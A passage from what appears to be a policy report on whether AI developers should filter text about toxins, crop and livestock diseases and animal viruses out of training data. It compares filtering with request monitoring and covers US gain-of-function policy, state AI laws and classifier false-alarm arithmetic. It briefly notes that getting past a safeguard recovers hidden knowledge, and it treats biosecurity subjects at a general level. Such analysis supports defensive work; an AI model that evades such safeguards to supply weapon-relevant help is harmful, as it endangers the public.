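Poison treatment is harder still, because some of the facts that help a doctor would also help a poisoner. A doctor needs to recognise the symptoms, judge whether the dose was dangerous and know how soon the patient may get worse. A model without that knowledge could still use a medical manual if given one, but a parent asking about a child who has eaten a poisonous plant won't have one.

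These uses also affect how well a filter could work. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for scientific knowledge because it is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents. Expert methods for producing a toxin may fit that description. A toxin's effects on the body and its dangerous dose probably do not, because they also appear in medical textbooks, food guidance, encyclopedias and reports of criminal trials. A narrow filter would leave plenty of text that teaches the model these facts, and a filter broad enough to remove them would also remove much of the medical text. The experiment used a benchmark centred on pandemic agents, so this argument about toxins is an inference that needs testing.

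### Filtering the text or watching the requests

For toxins, a developer can reduce many of these problems by keeping the text in the training data and controlling how the model responds. A person who asks whether food from a swollen tin is safe may need the same page as a person who asks how to get more of the toxin. A filter has to keep or remove that page for both of them, while a safeguard that checks their questions can let the model answer the first person and refuse the second.

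*Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) describes a safeguard of this kind for chemistry, called SciGuard, which judges requests in context and leaves the underlying model's knowledge intact. On 200 general-knowledge questions, GPT-4 scored 85.5% with SciGuard and 83.5% without it, a difference of only four questions, so the safeguard did not visibly reduce performance. With an added instruction to avoid risk, SciGuard scored much lower on the chemistry questions of Li and colleagues. GPT-4 still had the knowledge, so the lower score reflects caution, and someone who got past the safeguard could recover the answers.

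That weakness matters less for toxins than for pandemic agents. If monitoring fails once and someone poisons several people, the harm is terrible but limited, and the developer can repair the safeguard before the next attempt. One failure with a pandemic virus could be irreparable. Monitoring has also already caught suspicious work on toxins. Two of the five cases of possible biological misuse that Anthropic described in 2026 involved toxins or venoms.

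O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter sensitive material out of a model's training data, keep it in a separate database, and let the model consult it only when working for trusted users. This would suit toxins well, because a hospital's poison unit could get full answers while an anonymous user could not. The company would still have to decide which documents belong in the database, and the parent with the sick child, as an anonymous user, would not get full answers.

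All of this assumes that users reach the model through a company that can see their questions. Nobody sees the questions put to an open-weight model, which is the best argument for filtering toxins. Filtering is far harder to undo by retraining than safeguards added later, and a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot correct the copies.

Filtering also does not stop a model from using information supplied in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that a language model had written from the abstracts of biology papers, and they included the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well because they could use the abstracts. The researchers note that a person who can find such a passage by searching could also read it without the model, so the model adds little in that case. Much about the best-known toxins has been public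 for decades, which limits what a filter could achieve. A filter might still prevent a model from giving expert help with combining scattered facts and solving practical problems.

A filter for open-weight models could therefore target the small set of documents about making a toxin more potent or turning it into a weapon. Some researchers state such aims openly. Crowley and Dando, for example, cite Indian defence scientists who said they were studying native plants in search of future weapons for self-defence. Doctors and food inspectors would lose very little if a filter removed papers like these. Much more of the literature has no stated purpose, or has a medical one that a classifier could not verify. For that literature, a company that keeps its model's weights private will probably do better to monitor users' requests than to filter the training data.

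## Crop and livestock diseases: does economic harm count?

Unlike toxins, many crop and livestock diseases can spread but cannot kill people, so a developer has to decide whether the economic losses they cause are bad enough to justify removing text about them from training data.

The case for leaving these diseases out of the filters is that lost money, unlike lost lives, can be replaced. Farmers and vets also use much of the same knowledge to recognise and contain outbreaks that weren't deliberate. The case for including them is that the losses can be very large, and that in some places a failed harvest means hunger.

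### What large outbreaks have cost

Natural and accidental outbreaks give the best idea of how large the economic harm can be. Britain's 2001 epidemic of foot-and-mouth disease, a viral disease of cattle, sheep and pigs, was discovered in February and lasted until September. Officials and farmers had more than six million animals slaughtered, over four million to control the disease and over two million for welfare reasons. *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, estimates that the epidemic cost the public sector over £3 billion and the private sector over £5 billion. The National Audit Office's *The government is not sufficiently prepared for the increasing risk* puts the total cost at £13.8 billion in 2023–24 prices.

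Some of the private loss had little to do with livestock. The Independent reported that it fell notably on the tourist industry.

Lost trade can account for much of the damage too. *Food Security as National Security*, a 2026 review by Burns, Iyer and colleagues of research on threats to the US food supply, cites an estimate that a 1997 foot-and-mouth outbreak cost Taiwan more than $1 billion in lost trade alone. It also cites USDA-sponsored modelling in which trade restrictions caused most of the economic loss from an outbreak among American pigs. The cost of a livestock disease therefore depends heavily on how other countries react to the diagnosis.

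Bird flu is the main recent example. The National Audit Office counted 7.2 million birds culled in Britain's recent outbreaks of the severe form. Burns and colleagues describe the 2014–2015 epidemic in the United States as the most destructive animal health event in the country's history up to then. A new strain appeared in US chickens and dairy cattle in 2024.

These losses are large, but a human pandemic does far more damage. Anthropic's February risk report cites a United Nations forecast of $8.5 trillion in lost output from COVID-19. That is several hundred times the inflation-adjusted cost of the 2001 epidemic, and it doesn't include the deaths. The gap would be smaller for a panzootic that hit several major exporters at once, and a narrow filter would miss that threat too.

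Money is also a poor measure of harm where food is scarce. In a rich country, a failed harvest mostly means imports and higher prices. Even there, shortages and panic buying could leave some people without enough food, according to *Agricultural Crop Security*, Mackelprang and Friedman's 2021 study of US readiness for attacks on crops. The study adds that plant diseases are hard to eradicate completely and could reduce harvests for years. A family that lives on what it grows has fewer ways to cope. Its crop may be worth very little on the market, so a disease that caused widespread hunger could look minor in dollars. A developer who counts only direct infections would miss deaths from that hunger, and one who counts only financial losses might miss them too.

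### Who has attacked crops and livestock

Burns and colleagues name the United States, Iraq and the Soviet Union among the countries that developed plant pathogens to attack crops. The US biological weapons programme was in decline by the 1970s, in line with the Biological Weapons Convention, but Mackelprang and Friedman point out that advances in biology have since made states more capable of building such weapons if they break the treaty. These programmes show that military planners took the threat seriously, but they provide little evidence about how useful a filter would be, because a state with its own plant pathologists has much less need of a chatbot.

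Attacks by people outside government are very rare. Burns and colleagues report two earlier counts. One found four documented cases between 1945 and 2012, with evidence of varying reliability. In the other, the terrorism researcher Peter Chalk found about a dozen twentieth-century cases of people outside government using pathogens against crops or livestock, but he thought only two could plausibly be called terrorism. By comparison, START's database of ideological attacks and plots has about two events a year involving toxins.

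Chalk's explanation is that sick animals and ruined fields don't give terrorists the dramatic scenes they usually want. If that is right, most potential attackers have lacked a motive and never get as far as needing the knowledge that filtering would remove from a model. Mackelprang and Friedman describe people who might want to carry out such attacks, such as a group that wants publicity without hurting anyone, or one that objects to a particular kind of farming. They also warn that the lack of serious attacks in the past is not a reliable guide to the future.

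Researchers also disagree about how much skill an attack would take. Chalk considers attacks on farming fairly undemanding compared with other large terrorist operations, while Mackelprang and Friedman stress that a large attack on crops would require expertise beyond laboratory work. Both may be right about attacks of different sizes. Someone damaging a neighbour's farm out of spite probably doesn't need a language model, so a filter would matter mainly for larger attacks, where a lack of expertise is more likely to be the obstacle.

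The official record may be missing some attacks on farms, because a deliberate outbreak can look natural. Investigators sometimes use scoring systems that add up clues such as unusual geography or unusually fast spread. Burns and colleagues describe a test of the most widely used one on 13 historical outbreaks. It classified eight of the 13 correctly, but recognised only three of the eight deliberate ones.

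An unexplained outbreak is weak evidence of an attack. In the 2014–15 bird flu epidemic, scientists agreed that wild waterfowl had brought the virus, but investigators never established how it got into many commercial farms. Officials can also suspect an attack that the evidence doesn't establish. In 2025 US prosecutors described the smuggling of a crop fungus as a possible case of agroterrorism, the usual term for deliberate attacks on farming. According to Burns and colleagues, there was no outbreak to investigate and nobody established malicious intent. They say the case rested on evidence such as customs records and statements to federal agents.

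### Whether the law counts property loss

Three US states have passed laws on catastrophic risks from the most powerful AI models, and all three count property loss. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, sets the threshold at over 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in property damage and losses, even if nobody is hurt.

Besides meeting the threshold, the harm must arise from a single incident, and the AI model must have done one of a few listed things, such as giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. The risk must also be foreseeable, and the developer's conduct must contribute materially to the harm.

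A sufficiently destructive attack on crops or livestock could probably qualify under SB 53. The law doesn't define "biological weapon", so a court might have to decide whether the term covers a disease that harms only animals or plants. There is a good argument that it does. The federal statute behind the agricultural select agent lists is called the Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act, so US law already treats deliberate attacks on farming as a form of bioterrorism.

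It is harder to say which losses count towards the $1 billion. Slaughtered cattle and destroyed crops are clearly property. If an attack led to the slaughter of six million animals, roughly the number in 2001, they would need to be worth only about $170 each on average to pass the threshold. It is less certain that lost tourism and exports count. SB 53 includes intangible property, which might cover a contract that a foreign buyer has already signed, but probably not sales that an exporter only hoped to make.

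The bill's earlier wording may have covered financial losses more broadly. In July 2025, a committee analysis for the California State Assembly described a threshold of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". By September, another Assembly analysis gave the present wording, which lowered the number of casualties to 50 and dropped the reference to money. Dropping that reference weakened the argument for counting purely financial losses.

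New York's law uses the same definition of catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not count a fall in the value of equity as property loss, so a drop in a meat company's share price would not count toward the $1 billion threshold. The governor of Illinois signed a third law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its definition is virtually identical to the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

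All three laws exclude risks from information that is already publicly accessible. California's exclusion applies when the information is available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. If a chatbot only repeated a veterinary manual, the resulting harm would probably fall outside the definition, but the exclusion might not apply if the chatbot combined scattered facts into advice that nobody could find in one place. The law therefore applies to what a model adds to public sources, while a pretraining filter mostly removes the public sources themselves.

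SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they reduce that risk. It doesn't require them to filter their training data, so they could choose to rely on refusals and monitoring. But the framework is supposed to address catastrophic risk as the law defines it, which includes property damage. A company whose threshold covers only mass casualties, as Google DeepMind's did in May 2025, would leave that out. California is still implementing the law, and in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi et al. (2026) expect the state's choices to affect AI rules well beyond California.

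If the two thresholds were treated as equivalent, each death or serious injury would equal about $20 million of property. Legislators may not have intended that comparison, and few people would accept it as a moral rule. Still, the law gives a developer a reason to assess agricultural attacks, even if the developer then decides that human pandemics deserve most of its effort.

### Why agriculture gets less attention

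Most research on who carries out biological attacks, and why, concerns attacks on people. Responsibility for farming is also split between animal health officials, who know how to investigate a livestock disease, and the police, who have the power to investigate a crime. Burns and colleagues cite a 2005 study that found almost no criminal intelligence on threats to farming, and a 2026 assessment by RAND, a research organisation, that still lists tracing the source of agricultural attacks as an unmet need.

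Some of this neglect has practical reasons. USDA officials told Mackelprang and Friedman that nearly all plant disease outbreaks are natural or accidental, and that containing one takes much the same work whatever its cause. Training many people to recognise attacks may therefore be a low priority. Mackelprang and Friedman want more of this training because a deliberate outbreak may require extra steps, such as preserving evidence or searching a wider area. Their concern is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the department is wrong to spend most of its effort on natural and accidental outbreaks.

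Crops get even less attention than livestock. Burns and colleagues attribute this partly to a long history of stronger protection for animals. Another reason is that many crops are in the ground for only part of the year, so a pathogen can run out of hosts when the season ends. Critics of the US select agent list have complained for years that it includes too few plant pathogens.

Universities rarely teach biosecurity to people going into the farm business. Shang and Ibbotson (2026), in *The urgent need for Biosecurity education within the Agribusiness Sector*, surveyed 199 courses related to agribusiness and found clear biosecurity content in only 4%, or about eight courses. None of them covered agroterrorism or biological weapons. The survey doesn't show what vets or plant pathologists learn, but it suggests that many future managers of farms and food companies get no biosecurity training.

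Poor preparation can make an outbreak expensive even when nobody intends harm. Before 2001, British officials planned for no more than ten infected premises at once because they thought the risk of foot-and-mouth was low. By the time anyone discovered the 2001 outbreak, the virus had reached at least 57 farms, and it eventually infected about 2,000 premises. The National Audit Office now finds that key public bodies would probably struggle with another major outbreak.

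AI developers may have left farming out of their tests and filters for similar reasons, without judging the danger to be small. Dance reports in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, an April 2026 New York Times investigation, that Google's Gemini answered a question about how pathogens could harm livestock industries. That answer alone doesn't show uplift, because economists and governments publish studies of the damage animal diseases do.

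### What farmers and vets need to know

A grower is often the first person to see a new plant disease. Mackelprang and Friedman illustrate the usual response with a hypothetical farmer who finds unfamiliar long, pale stripes on her maize. She sends photographs of the leaves to the state plant health office and asks about treatment. An official or an extension agent, who brings university research to farmers, may then visit to take samples. If the disease looks new or especially serious, USDA confirms the diagnosis and helps contain it.

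This system works only if someone notices a problem and reports it. A language model could help a grower decide whether to report a striped leaf today or wait until next week. To help tell dangerous diseases from common ones, the model needs information about what both look like.

Even diseases on the select agent list turn up in ordinary businesses. Mackelprang and Friedman describe a listed bacterium that arrived in American greenhouses several times on imported geraniums, most recently in the spring of 2020. Each time, officials destroyed the infected and exposed plants and eradicated the disease before it reached potato or tomato fields. A filter that removed every document naming this bacterium would make a model less useful to the greenhouse owners most likely to encounter it.

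Vets and livestock farmers need similar knowledge so that they can recognise diseases quickly. In the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, the disease was hard to detect in sheep, which helped it spread before anyone raised the alarm. Vets are trained to recognise such diseases, but a farmer has to suspect a problem before calling one. A farmer who consults a model that has lost much of its veterinary knowledge might get reassurance instead of advice to call the authorities.

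Almost any farm can use advice on symptoms, reporting, disinfection and quarantine, but very few people outside a laboratory need a paper on making a livestock virus more harmful. Information about how a disease travels between farms is harder to classify, because farmers need it to keep the disease out and it could also help someone spread it.

A rough calculation shows why a filter's breadth matters. Suppose that filtering agricultural text reduced the yearly chance of an attack as costly as the 2001 epidemic (£13.8 billion) by one in a thousand. The filter would save £13.8 million a year on average. Suppose also that natural and accidental outbreaks cost the same country £500 million a year. If worse advice from AI models raised that cost by just 3%, or £15 million a year, the filter would do more economic harm than good. The one-in-a-thousand reduction and the £500 million are invented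 for illustration, and the balance would change if the attack also caused hunger. A filter that removed only specialist papers on making pathogens more harmful would be unlikely to raise the cost of outbreaks by 3%, but one that removed every document naming a listed disease might.

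## Research on animal diseases that could infect people

Unlike livestock diseases, which already cause the damage a filter would be meant to prevent, an animal virus that has never infected anyone may do no damage now, but it could cause a human pandemic if it adapts to people. A developer who filters text on human pandemic threats therefore has to decide whether to treat papers on such viruses as pandemic research or as ordinary veterinary science and wildlife biology.

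### Viruses that change category

Aatresh and Lipsitch (2025), in *What is the relationship between viral prospecting in animals and medical countermeasure development?*, cite an estimate that spillover from animals causes about 60% of the events in which a new human disease appears or a known one changes or spreads. About 70% of those spillovers come from wildlife. They also cite one estimate that more than 600,000 undiscovered viruses in birds and mammals might be able to infect people, and another that puts the number at 10,000 in mammals alone. A developer can't list viruses that nobody has found, and these estimates are too far apart to show how many would be missing from the list.

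A known virus can also become a human threat long after its discovery. Scientists identified Rift Valley fever virus in 1931 during an outbreak on a Kenyan sheep farm, and Aatresh and Lipsitch date the first documented human outbreak to 1975. For more than forty years, papers about the virus would mostly have looked like research on a sheep disease. Scientists discovered monkeypox virus in research monkeys in 1958. Doctors first saw it in a person in 1970, and in 2022 it caused an international emergency.

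Other viruses may be less dangerous than they look. In 2016 a US-funded project discovered Bombali virus, a relative of Ebola that appears able to enter human cells. Laboratory studies suggest that it is unlikely to make people seriously ill, and nobody has documented a human infection. A filter covering the whole Ebola family would remove papers on Bombali virus, while one limited to viruses known to infect people would keep them. Neither rule is safe in general, because the next relative of Ebola to be discovered might be more dangerous.

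### Surveillance, prediction and experiments

Three kinds of research deal with such viruses, and they carry different risks.

Field surveillance tracks infections in animals. In *The value of virological research in wildlife*, Lowen, Runstadler and Lakdawala (2026) give examples of how it is used. Farmers need to know when a severe strain of bird flu is moving through migratory birds so they can protect their animals and workers. People who live near bats need to know which colonies carry Marburg virus. Health officials use counts of hantavirus in rodents to decide how much effort to put into preventing human exposure. Some researchers also study spillovers that have already happened. In *A Roadmap of Primary Pandemic Prevention Through Spillover Investigation*, Gurley and Plowright (2025) draw on their work on Hendra and Nipah viruses to show how such investigations can lead to ways of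 preventing the next spillover.

In prediction research, scientists look for unknown viruses and try to estimate which could infect people. Aatresh and Lipsitch call the systematic search for such viruses "viral prospecting". The best-known programme is PREDICT, which the US Agency for International Development and the University of California, Davis ran from 2009 to 2020 with partners in more than 30 countries. PREDICT tried to rank the spillover risk of the viruses it found, using risk factors from published studies and experts, according to *Current research and future directions for realizing the ideal One-Health approach*.

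In some laboratory experiments, scientists deliberately change a virus's host range, the set of species it can infect. In the most disputed case, they produced a bird flu virus that could spread between mammals. People often call this "gain-of-function" research. According to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), virologists use the term for many kinds of experiment, a lot of them low-risk, and some experts prefer narrower names for the dangerous ones.

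A single project can combine all three kinds of work by collecting viruses from bats, ranking them and testing a few in human cells. If one paper reports the whole project, a filter like the one in the *Deep Ignorance* study would remove the bat survey along with the experiment, because one high-scoring passage is enough to exclude the entire paper.

### Does finding viruses early help people prepare?

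Supporters of viral prospecting have argued that finding a dangerous virus before it reaches people would let vaccine developers start early. Aatresh and Lipsitch tested that claim against the historical record.

Researchers found that, of about 250 viruses known to infect people, 11 had been isolated from animals or insects before the first cluster of human cases. Three of the 11 have since caused notable outbreaks: monkeypox, Rift Valley fever and Zika. No regulator has licensed a human vaccine for Rift Valley fever or Zika, and the vaccines for monkeypox began as smallpox vaccines. In these three cases, early discovery did not lead to a vaccine in time.

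They also list seven virus outbreaks that the World Health Organization declared international emergencies. Only two involved a new strain or species, and both of those viruses came from families that scientists had already studied extensively. Four major health bodies publish lists of the viruses that most need vaccines and treatments, and this century's systematic searches for new animal viruses had not added any to those lists.

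PREDICT's results were modest too. Its teams collected more than 500,000 samples, mainly from over 70,000 animals, and found hundreds of new viruses. Only one was a new species known to cause human disease, and researchers found it while helping investigate an outbreak that had already begun.

Aatresh and Lipsitch conclude that vaccine makers already have enough targets. Ten of the 26 virus families that infect people have no approved human vaccine. Marburg virus has caused outbreaks since 1967, and scientists confirmed in 2007 that fruit bats carry it, but there is still no approved vaccine. Most work on a Marburg vaccine followed a large human outbreak in Angola, not the discovery in bats.

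Lowen and colleagues reply that this test almost guarantees a negative answer, because vaccines take many years to develop and a company cannot show that one works against a virus that isn't infecting anyone. Knowing about a virus in advance can still help researchers develop diagnostic tests, choose representative strains for a vaccine and reduce infection among animals before people are exposed. Lowen and colleagues also value discovery for its own sake and worry that readers will take the criticism of prospecting as an argument against all research on wildlife.

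In their *Reply to Lowen et al.* (2026), Lipsitch and Aatresh say they chose vaccines because leading supporters of prospecting had promised vaccines. Governments had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on prospecting programmes, and supporters had proposed spending billions more.

The two sides ended the exchange closer than their papers' titles suggest. Lowen and colleagues accept that "simple cataloging" of animal viruses probably has little direct benefit to public health at present. Aatresh and Lipsitch left surveillance of known viruses out of their study and suggest more monitoring of people who work closely with animals. Neither side gives a developer any reason to filter out a survey of bird flu in wild ducks. They disagree about catalogues and rankings of viruses that have not yet infected anyone.

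### Does it also help an attacker?

Aatresh and Lipsitch measured benefits but did not weigh them against risks. The case that this research could help an attacker comes mainly from biosecurity specialists. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, a 2021 paper, warns that publishing the particular changes that make a virus more dangerous could help someone recreate or enhance it. It also warns that large programmes to collect animal viruses and study them in laboratories could cause accidents and produce knowledge that others could misuse.

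The second warning conflicts with what some supporters of prospecting want. Peter Daszak, whom Aatresh and Lipsitch quote, imagined countries uploading the genetic sequences of new viruses almost in real time so that others could work out which ones threaten people. Sharing such information faster and more openly makes it more useful to health officials, but also easier for anyone else to obtain.

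The more accurate a ranking is, the more it would help an attacker. Aatresh and Lipsitch doubt that scientists have the data to predict spillover reliably, because scientists often cannot trace the source of past outbreaks. If Aatresh and Lipsitch are right, today's rankings would mislead an attacker about as often as they mislead vaccine developers, and someone who picked a virus from one might well get something like Bombali virus. Better predictions would make the rankings more useful to both groups, so an AI developer who keeps prediction papers in the training data now might need to reconsider in a few years.

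Experiments test whether a change to a virus works, which researchers would otherwise have to guess, and some virologists say this makes them necessary. *Pandemic risk stemming from the bovine H5N1 outbreak*, a review of the bird flu outbreak in cattle, argues that because pandemics arise when viruses evolve, scientists need to study altered viruses that could easily evolve from today's, not only the strains now in circulation. The review blames cautious regulators and public hostility to virology for discouraging this work. But the information that would warn health officials which changes to look for is largely the same information that *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* argues should be kept from attackers.

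### The policy of 2024 and the order that replaced it

The US government has tried several times to define which experiments are too risky. In May 2024, the White House released a policy that put dual-use research of concern and research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential under one system of review. The second category covered work that could make a pathogen more able to cause a pandemic. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the policy was meant to address risks to agriculture, food security and the economy as well as to public health.

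Marc Lipsitch, who had pushed for tighter rules since the bird flu experiments, gave the 2024 policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was clearer and more specific than the previous guidance, but he was disappointed by how little the public would learn about risky projects.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days and to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The White House released the replacement, dated 20 July 2026, on 28 July.

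### What the July 2026 policy covers

The new policy describes itself as a shift from lists to risk. It defines research as dangerous gain-of-function research if it meets two conditions. First, the research must seek, achieve, or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes. Second, it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". ASPR, the preparedness office at HHS, publishes the full definition.

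One of the seven outcomes is altering a biological agent's host range or its tropism, meaning the kinds of cell or tissue it infects. The other six are:

- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from reversed versions of life's normal molecules
- weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine
- making the agent resistant to medical or agricultural treatments, or harder to detect
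- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The policy's "biological agents" include bacteria, viruses, fungi and biologically derived toxins that can harm people, animals, plants or other living things. The policy therefore treats a paper on a pig virus the same as a paper on a human virus, provided both meet the two conditions. Summaries of the policy can easily leave out animals and plants. For example, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) lists greater susceptibility of a "human host population" as one of the outcomes, but the policy also names animal and plant populations.

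For the second condition, the federal policy gives trade losses or restrictions on an important farm commodity as an example of a serious consequence. It is unclear whether lost exports count towards California's $1 billion threshold. The federal policy also allows smaller effects on farming, health care, tourism, hunting and fishing to add up to a serious consequence but, unlike California's law, sets no figure for how large the total must be.

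| Activity | Treatment under the July 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | No federal funding |
| Research that could potentially produce one of the seven outcomes | Federal funding possible after an independent body reviews it |
| Purely computational research | Not prohibited, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person "of concern" |
| Privately funded research | Not prohibited, but institutions that receive federal life sciences money must report dangerous or potentially dangerous projects |
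| Publication of results | Not prohibited, but journals could consider stricter review |

The policy leaves the select agent rules unchanged, but it covers a computer-designed organism once a research proposal includes plans to create it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet, but that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous biology. The policy also sets no rules for what an AI developer may train on.

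A government agency can still choose a narrower scope for a different purpose. In August 2026, NIH, the main US funder of medical research, proposed new laboratory safety rules limited to research with a known or potential risk to human health (NIH, 2026). The rules would cover natural agents that cause disease in people, and most genetically modified organisms if they might endanger people. An unmodified bat virus that has never made anyone ill would apparently not be covered until someone altered it.

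### The government's reasons and scientists' objections

The government argues that some experiments are too dangerous to run, whatever scientists might learn from them. In the HHS press release *Stopping high risk life sciences research*, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. says the government has a duty to protect Americans and not to fund research that could put them at risk. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya says that the overwhelming majority of biomedical research brings enormous benefits and that the strictest scrutiny is for work that could create extraordinary risks. HHS adds that work on vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests can continue under safeguards.

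HHS says that the new approach looks at the possible consequences of research "rather than a limited list of pathogens". This might help with animal viruses. An experiment could make a virus dangerous that is missing from every list because it infects only bats.

Many scientists think the policy's wording is too loose. ASM (2026), the American Society for Microbiology, objects that the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research is ambiguous, even though dangerous research gets no federal money and potentially dangerous research may. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current funding and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Cautious scientists might therefore avoid the whole area. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that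 she thinks the policy is intended "to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease.

Lipsitch's reaction is more informative because he has spent years asking for stricter controls. He told Reardon that the policy could prove anything from too permissive to too restrictive, depending on how officials carry it out.

The pause that began in 2025 offers some evidence of over-reach. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute, the government halted about 40 projects as possible dangerous gain-of-function research. Roughly half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some were antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen. These decisions show what can happen when officials have to sort research by broad descriptions of risk, though they came before the new definition and so don't show how reviewers will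 apply it.

Others question whether stopping research is the right remedy. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on work that helps detect and treat disease. Brenna Doran, an infection control consultant, asked in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens* (2026) what gap in the existing safeguards another oversight committee would fill.

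How strict the policy is will depend heavily on guidance from each funding agency. The policy sets the deadline for this guidance at 120 days in one place and 180 days in another, so it is due in either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects the agency had already paused will stay on hold until its own requirements are ready.

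### What a filter could borrow

Like the approach of Pannu and colleagues, the policy classifies research by what it does to a virus as well as by which species the virus infects now. A filter could therefore remove a paper on how scientists enabled an animal virus to infect a new species, even if the virus has never infected a person. This solves much of the problem of viruses that change category, because the developer no longer has to guess which ones will eventually infect people.

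The test would keep most prediction papers, because ranking viruses found in nature doesn't produce any of the seven outcomes. The policy mentions information hazards only as a possible consequence of research that meets the first condition. A developer who wanted to remove catalogues of risky animal viruses would need another justification, such as the BDL-2 tier, which would restrict data on whether animal viruses, including unaltered ones, can infect people.

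The test is hard to apply to text because virologists use the phrase "host range" both when they measure which species a virus infects and when they change it. A keyword filter therefore could not separate a field survey from an experiment, and a classifier would have to learn the difference from labelled examples. The policy's wording also covers changes to host range in either direction, including those that make a virus less able to infect people. Only the second condition would keep a paper on such a change out of scope.

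Classifying a published paper is in one respect easier than reviewing a research proposal. The government's reviewers must predict what an experiment will do, while a published paper usually reports what happened. But the paper probably won't discuss how much damage the altered virus could do to public health or farm exports, and a classifier can use only the paper's text. The government's review body will include specialists in microbiology, medicine, agriculture and security, can ask for more information, and has about 90 days to reach a recommendation.

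Under the policy, research has "the potential" to produce an outcome if experts in the field would expect that outcome "with a non-trivial likelihood". An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. People who label examples for a classifier could use the same standard to keep papers in the training data if their connection to a dangerous experiment is remote. Labellers would still disagree about what "non-trivial" means, and the tuberculosis projects show how much a broad definition can cover.

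The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the projects that scientists have declared outside the policy. A developer could similarly have virologists read a random sample of the documents that a filter let through, as well as flagged documents, which were the only ones Chen and colleagues checked.

The policy might also eventually produce the labelled examples that developers lack. Scientists who apply for federal money must now state whether their research meets the definition, and journals may ask authors to report how their institution reviewed it. If journals printed that information with each paper, developers would have judgements from people who understood the experiment. But the labels would cover only new research from institutions under the policy, and most of what a model learns about animal viruses comes from papers published long before the policy existed.

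## What a wider filter costs, and whether its effect can be measured

Even when a developer defines a new category well, the classifier will make mistakes. Hazardous documents are so rare in web data that even a very accurate classifier removes far more harmless text than hazardous text. A developer who adds toxins or farm diseases to a filter therefore has to find out how much useful knowledge the model lost along with the hazardous knowledge, but the best-known tests are poorly suited to measuring either loss.

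### Rare targets and false alarms

As a hypothetical example, suppose a collection of one billion documents includes 10,000 hazardous ones in a newly added category, such as toxins. The classifier catches 90% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The filter then removes 9,000 hazardous documents, misses 1,000, and removes about a million harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of the removed documents are hazardous.

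If a test set had equal numbers of hazardous and harmless documents, 99.9% of the documents the same classifier flagged would be hazardous. In the real collection, harmless documents outnumber hazardous ones by 100,000 to one, so accuracy on a balanced test set is a very poor guide to how much harmless text a filter will remove.

A second classifier can greatly reduce the number of harmless documents removed. It reads only the million or so documents that the first one flagged, so the developer can use a larger and slower model. Suppose it also recognises 90% of the hazardous documents it reads, and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. (This error rate is ten times the first classifier's because these are the harmless documents that the first classifier got wrong.) The filter now removes 8,100 hazardous documents and about 10,000 harmless ones. The second pass cuts the loss of harmless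 documents by 99%, but leaves another 900 hazardous documents in the training data.

The gain is much smaller if both classifiers make the same mistakes, which is likely if they learned from the same examples. The last row of the table assumes that the second classifier confirms 30% of the first one's false alarms.

| Invented filter | Hazardous documents removed | Hazardous documents missed | Harmless documents removed | Hazardous share of removals |
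|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 9,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.9% |
| Two passes, mostly different mistakes | 8,100 | 1,900 | 10,000 | 45% |
| Two passes, often the same mistakes | 8,100 | 1,900 | 300,000 | 2.6% |

False alarms tend to fall on text that resembles the target. They can therefore weaken a model's knowledge of particular subjects, even though a million documents is only 0.1% of the collection and removing that many at random would hardly affect the model. If the collection held two million documents on food safety, toxicology and poisoning, and half the false alarms fell among them, the filter would remove a quarter of the documents on those subjects. Each added category brings its own false alarms, and their number doesn't fall when the target is rarer. The one-pass filter would still remove a million harmless documents if there were only 1,000 hazardous ones to find.

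O'Brien and colleagues did not measure error rates on their real training data because labelling enough of it would have been very difficult, but they think their filters probably raise many false alarms. Their keyword list alone removed 8.42% of the main collection, or roughly 35 million documents. When a classifier reviewed those documents and removed only the ones it scored above 0.5, the share removed fell to 0.94%, or just under four million.

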